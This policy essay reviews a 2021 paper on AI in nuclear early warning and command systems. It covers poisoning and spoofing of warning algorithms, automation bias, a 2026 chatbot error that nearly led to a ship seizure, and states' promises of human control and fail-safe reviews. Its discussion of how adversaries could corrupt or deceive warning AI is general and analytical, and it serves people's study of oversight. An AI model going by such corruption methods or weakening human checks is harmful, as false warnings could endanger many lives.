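Hruby and Miller want developers to test algorithms rigorously against poisoning and spoofing before deployment, then keep validating the system in use so that operators would notice either one promptly. Operators can compare the system's output with missile tests and space launches whose details they later confirm, but these peacetime launches do not show how the system would behave in a large attack or while an adversary was trying to deceive it. Operators can also use AI to look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault, which Agahi considers especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

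DIU has made progress by requiring suppliers to document their algorithms, training data and test data so that the government can evaluate them. The software must also show how it reached its answers, attach confidence scores and record where its data came from. The record of sources may be the most useful of these, because it lets an analyst go back to the original sensor. But the same system produces both the answer and the confidence score, so a successful deception could result in a false answer with a high score.

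DIU also wants the software to update its models of weapons' performance continuously, in real time. This would help it keep up with new missiles, but the tested version would soon be out of date, and an adversary would have a chance to corrupt the models after deployment. Developers could reduce the danger by holding each update until it had passed a fixed set of tests, though this would slow the updates.

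Old data can mislead a system too. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the military's Maven targeting system, and that Palantir, its maker, later changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. The role of AI is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame people rather than AI. On either account, someone needed to check whether the information was still true, which testing the algorithm alone would not have done.

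### The human check

Hruby and Miller doubt that a human check is enough to catch what testing misses, although many plans rely on one. People tend to distrust a machine's advice at first, especially when it conflicts with their experience. Some research suggests that they later tend towards automation bias, accepting the machine's answer even against their own expert judgement. In early warning, a person may also struggle to notice an error or work out an independent answer in the time available.

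Recent research on chatbots provides similar evidence. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton business school study which found that users spent less and less time checking a language model's answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The article also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. Missile-warning crews train for their work and use different tools, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But a false warning of nuclear attack is one of these rare exceptions, and Stanislav Petrov had to use his own judgement when he faced one in 1983.

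In 2020, General O'Shaughnessy proposed putting people "on the loop" in missile detection. A supervisor would then have to notice an error and intervene while the warning was already on its way to the leadership. The president would gain time because the people best placed to spot a mistake would have less of it.

DIU asks for alerts that could support a person in the loop, a person on the loop or a fully automated process. US Strategic Command appears to be more cautious. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, it promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. If "informing" includes missile warning, a person would have to approve the warning itself.

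In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error got past people who were supposed to catch it. An intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, but the military had already begun preparing to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

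Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives CNN's account in more detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

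Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the analyst may simply have failed to check the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without questioning their source. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The report's format probably added to the problem, because it gave readers no obvious reason to treat a chatbot's mistake differently from an analyst's finding.

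This happened without any poisoning or spoofing, and the system was not part of nuclear warning. Human review stopped the operation, but only after several people had handled the report. The officials could delay boarding a ship while they checked, whereas officers assessing a missile warning would have only minutes.

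## What the report asked of nuclear states and what they have done

Hruby and Miller end their paper with three recommendations. First, the US national security agencies should prioritize research on fail-safe protocols and on low-risk ways to use AI where errors would be very harmful, and should publish it where security allows. Second, nuclear states should adopt and announce policies on the role of people in their nuclear weapon systems, on limits to AI, or both. Third, governments should make AI in nuclear weapons a priority for international talks. For this, Hruby and Miller adopt a suggestion from Jessica Cox and Heather Williams that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) make emerging technology such as AI a standing topic on their annual agenda.

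The paper also offers three model statements that a nuclear state could adopt:

- Humans will always authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- The state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems.
- AI decision-support systems within NC3 will always offer non-nuclear responses as well as nuclear ones.

Four nuclear states have since made promises similar to the first statement, but without mentioning autonomous weapons or the options that software should offer.

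### Promises of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their commitment in 2022, in a joint document for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Western commitment is broader, though Saltini and Pan treat the US–China one as an echo of it. As the three governments restated it in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), it covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Informing a decision could include early warning, so a state that let software send an unchecked warning to its president might break the Western commitment while keeping the US–China one. Whether it did would depend on which actions each government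 counts as critical, which the statement does not specify.

The paper's other two model statements would fill gaps. If a president authorised the launch of a fully autonomous nuclear weapon and it selected its own target hours later, that would satisfy the first statement but violate the second. The third concerns the list of options that leaders see. A president with less than ten minutes to decide will probably choose from a short list, so whatever produces the list has a lot of influence. Engineers could test compliance by running the software on many scenarios and checking that a non-nuclear option always appears. But the software could pass even if it always ranked that option last, and the wording does not settle whether waiting for better information counts as a response.

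In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, that required all nine nuclear-armed states to take a position. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of NC3 and urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet published policies on this to do so. It received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Although the resolution is not legally binding, no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

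| State | Promise of human control noted in the resolution | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | With China, over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Against |
| China | With the United States, over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| France, United Kingdom | Over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Against |
| Russia | None | Against |
| India, Pakistan | None | Abstained |
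| Israel, North Korea | None | Against |

The votes do not reliably show what these governments think of human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the text understated the potential benefits of AI, but repeated their own promise on human control in the same statement. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the reasons of China, Russia and Pakistan. China's objection was similar to the Western one. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the text ignored risks outside NC3, and that nuclear states differ in how they run these systems and how much they disclose.

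Some supporters were dissatisfied too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the sponsors had made the text much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland said the text neglected what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about the next steps.

Russia is the most important state in the table that has made no public promise, so other governments have no commitment to hold it to. This does not mean that Russia plans to automate a launch. In Podvig's account of its procedures, leaders confer and wait for confirmation of an attack.

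There is little reason to think the paper caused the 2022 and 2024 promises, although it came before both. Hruby and Miller credit the idea of human authorisation to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body that had published its final report five months earlier. France and the United Kingdom also describe their policy as long-standing. By 2022 Hruby was running the US nuclear weapons agency and could have pressed for the idea inside the government, but this does not show that she did.

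### What a promise of authorisation leaves out

A promise to require human authorisation rules out letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon without an order, but a machine could still start a nuclear war by supplying a false warning that leads a person to give the order.

Suppose software misreads satellite and radar data and falsely reports a confirmed attack. An analyst with a minute or two to check the report accepts it, advisers brief the president, and the president authorises a launch. People have acted at every step and the state has kept its promise. Even the Pentagon's "always/never" requirement would not clearly forbid this launch, because the president authorised it.

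Saltini and Pan argue that such errors can spread undetected through connected systems whether or not people are still involved in the decision. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI has sped up events so much that people need it to keep up.

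A promise that protected the data would have to describe how warnings reach leaders. For example, a state could promise that no attack warning would go to its president until a person had compared the data from two sensors, each interpreted separately. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. States would find this kind of promise harder to make because it would reveal something about how their systems work and might take up minutes that they think they need.

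There is still a good case for the simple version, partly because rivals can agree on it when they can agree on little else. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Liang, 2026) reports that the most recent US–Chinese talks on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and that China declined to continue them because of US arms transfers to Taiwan. A year after those talks, the two presidents still issued their statement on human control. The promise required no inspections, and a government that had no wish to automate a launch gave up nothing by making it.

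A public declaration can also reduce fear. Saltini and Pan warn that when states make no commitment, others may misread their intentions. A government that believed its rival had automated its retaliation might try to disable the system early in a crisis, which could look like the start of an attack. A declaration makes that belief less likely, but only as far as other governments trust it, and there is no simple way to verify one.

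Saltini and Pan also think that promises of human control create a false sense of security. That would be a serious problem if governments treated the matter as closed. But the 2024 statement probably didn't displace a stricter measure, since the two countries were not negotiating one. A better criticism is that they have not followed the statement with further measures.

### Research and fail-safe reviews

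Progress on the research recommendation is the hardest to judge from outside, because much of the work would be secret. Hruby and Miller asked for new test protocols, a framework for evaluating risk and ways to make systems fail safely. They wanted the United States to publish what it could and to work with other countries on topics that did not involve specific military applications. They reasoned that nuclear states are most likely to act responsibly if they fully understand the technology. Such openness is unusual advice about weapons, but the United States would be safer if Russian and Chinese engineers learned from its published work how to prevent false alarms.

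This research was still needed three years later. Saltini and Pan quote General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, calling for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the indirect entry of AI into nuclear decisions. The Defense Innovation Unit's demand that suppliers document their training and test data is useful, but it is a condition for buying software, not the open research programme the paper proposed.

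"Fail-safe" is also difficult to define for a warning system. A railway signal can fail safely by turning red, because stopping the trains prevents a collision. A warning system that goes silent when it detects a fault might miss a real attack, while one that raises an alarm might cause a war. The safest response to a fault would probably be to hand the work back to separate sensors and trained people, which is possible only if the military has kept both ready.

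A fail-safe review is broader than a fail-safe design. It is an independent examination of a country's nuclear systems for ways that someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. Hruby and Miller mention the idea only in an endnote, where they quote former Senator Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chair. Nunn wanted every nuclear state to review its weapons, command links and warning systems, and to develop a way to destroy its own missiles in flight if it launched them by mistake. Leaders could then send a signal to destroy missiles launched because of a false alarm, but an adversary who learned to imitate the signal could use it to defeat a real retaliation.

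The US Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear systems in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022, which became law four months after the paper appeared. This matches the paper's recommendation, but Nunn had already been calling for such reviews, so his campaign is more likely to have influenced Congress. In the equivalent act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That wording protects the order and its execution but does less to protect the information on which the president bases the decision. The joint promise with France and the United Kingdom at least mentions that information.

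NTI has become more doubtful about both human control and testing. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) reported a concern among NTI's science advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts and did not claim a consensus.

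Shaw and colleagues also warn that an adversary could use phone records and other digital traces to identify the people who run nuclear forces, then deceive or threaten them with tailored messages that nobody else sees. The 2021 paper's model statements do not address this danger, which would make the human in the loop a target as well as a safeguard. Shaw and colleagues want Congress to set up a national commission on nuclear security innovation and to draw commercial companies into the work. They argue that the United States should put innovation ahead of replacing Cold War systems with newer versions.

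In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, who co-wrote that study, called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can adequately test and validate a technology. NTI warns in its article that these assumptions may no longer hold.

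The doubt about testing is the biggest departure from the 2021 report. Hruby and Miller made testing and continuous validation a condition of using AI in early warning, and no state can meet that condition if adequate testing is impossible. Whether it is possible probably depends on the system. Engineers can measure how often a narrow filter discards missile tracks, even if they have too few real launches to be confident in the result. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence on any subject would be much harder to test. A review could help in both cases, without certifying that the AI is reliable, by establishing where the military uses it, what depends on its output and who would notice if it were wrong.

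The 2021 paper already doubted that a human check would catch every error, so NTI's view of the problem has changed less than its recommendations. NTI also still calls for declarations. In November 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (Williams, 2026) asked the United States, China and Russia to commit to meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use. It also asked for senior-level channels on AI and nuclear risk, and for each country to conduct its own periodic fail-safe reviews.

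### Talks among nuclear states

The standing agenda item that Cox and Heather Williams proposed would belong in the "P5 process", informal talks that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have held since 2010. The meetings are infrequent, and senior officials or technical experts attend, but never heads of state. Kimball (2026) reports in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* that the latest meeting took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. None of the five governments had publicly described what they discussed.

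There is no public sign that AI has become a standing item in the process, although officials may have raised it in private. The best available clue is what France, which chairs the process, told the NPT review conference in April 2026. Its foreign minister said France would urge the five to discuss reducing strategic risks, a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests and future talks on strategic stability. AI could come up under the first or last of these, but the minister did not mention it.

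Non-nuclear states have done more to put the subject on a formal agenda. Under the 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly provisionally listed AI in NC3 as a topic for its 2026 session. A separate, general resolution on military AI provided for a three-day meeting of member states in 2026. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the United States voted against this second resolution, though it had supported a similar text in 2024. US diplomats said the resolution risked leading to centralised global control over a critical technology. That objection would apply less to talks among a few nuclear states, and Russia also wanted the discussion to start with such talks.

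Those talks had mostly broken down by then. The United States ended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. US and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026, but the meeting was about US allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, and the points Liang lists do not include AI or human control. The three largest nuclear powers could still add AI to the dialogue's agenda. China may be more willing to take part than before, since Xi's statement ahead of the meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their arsenals.
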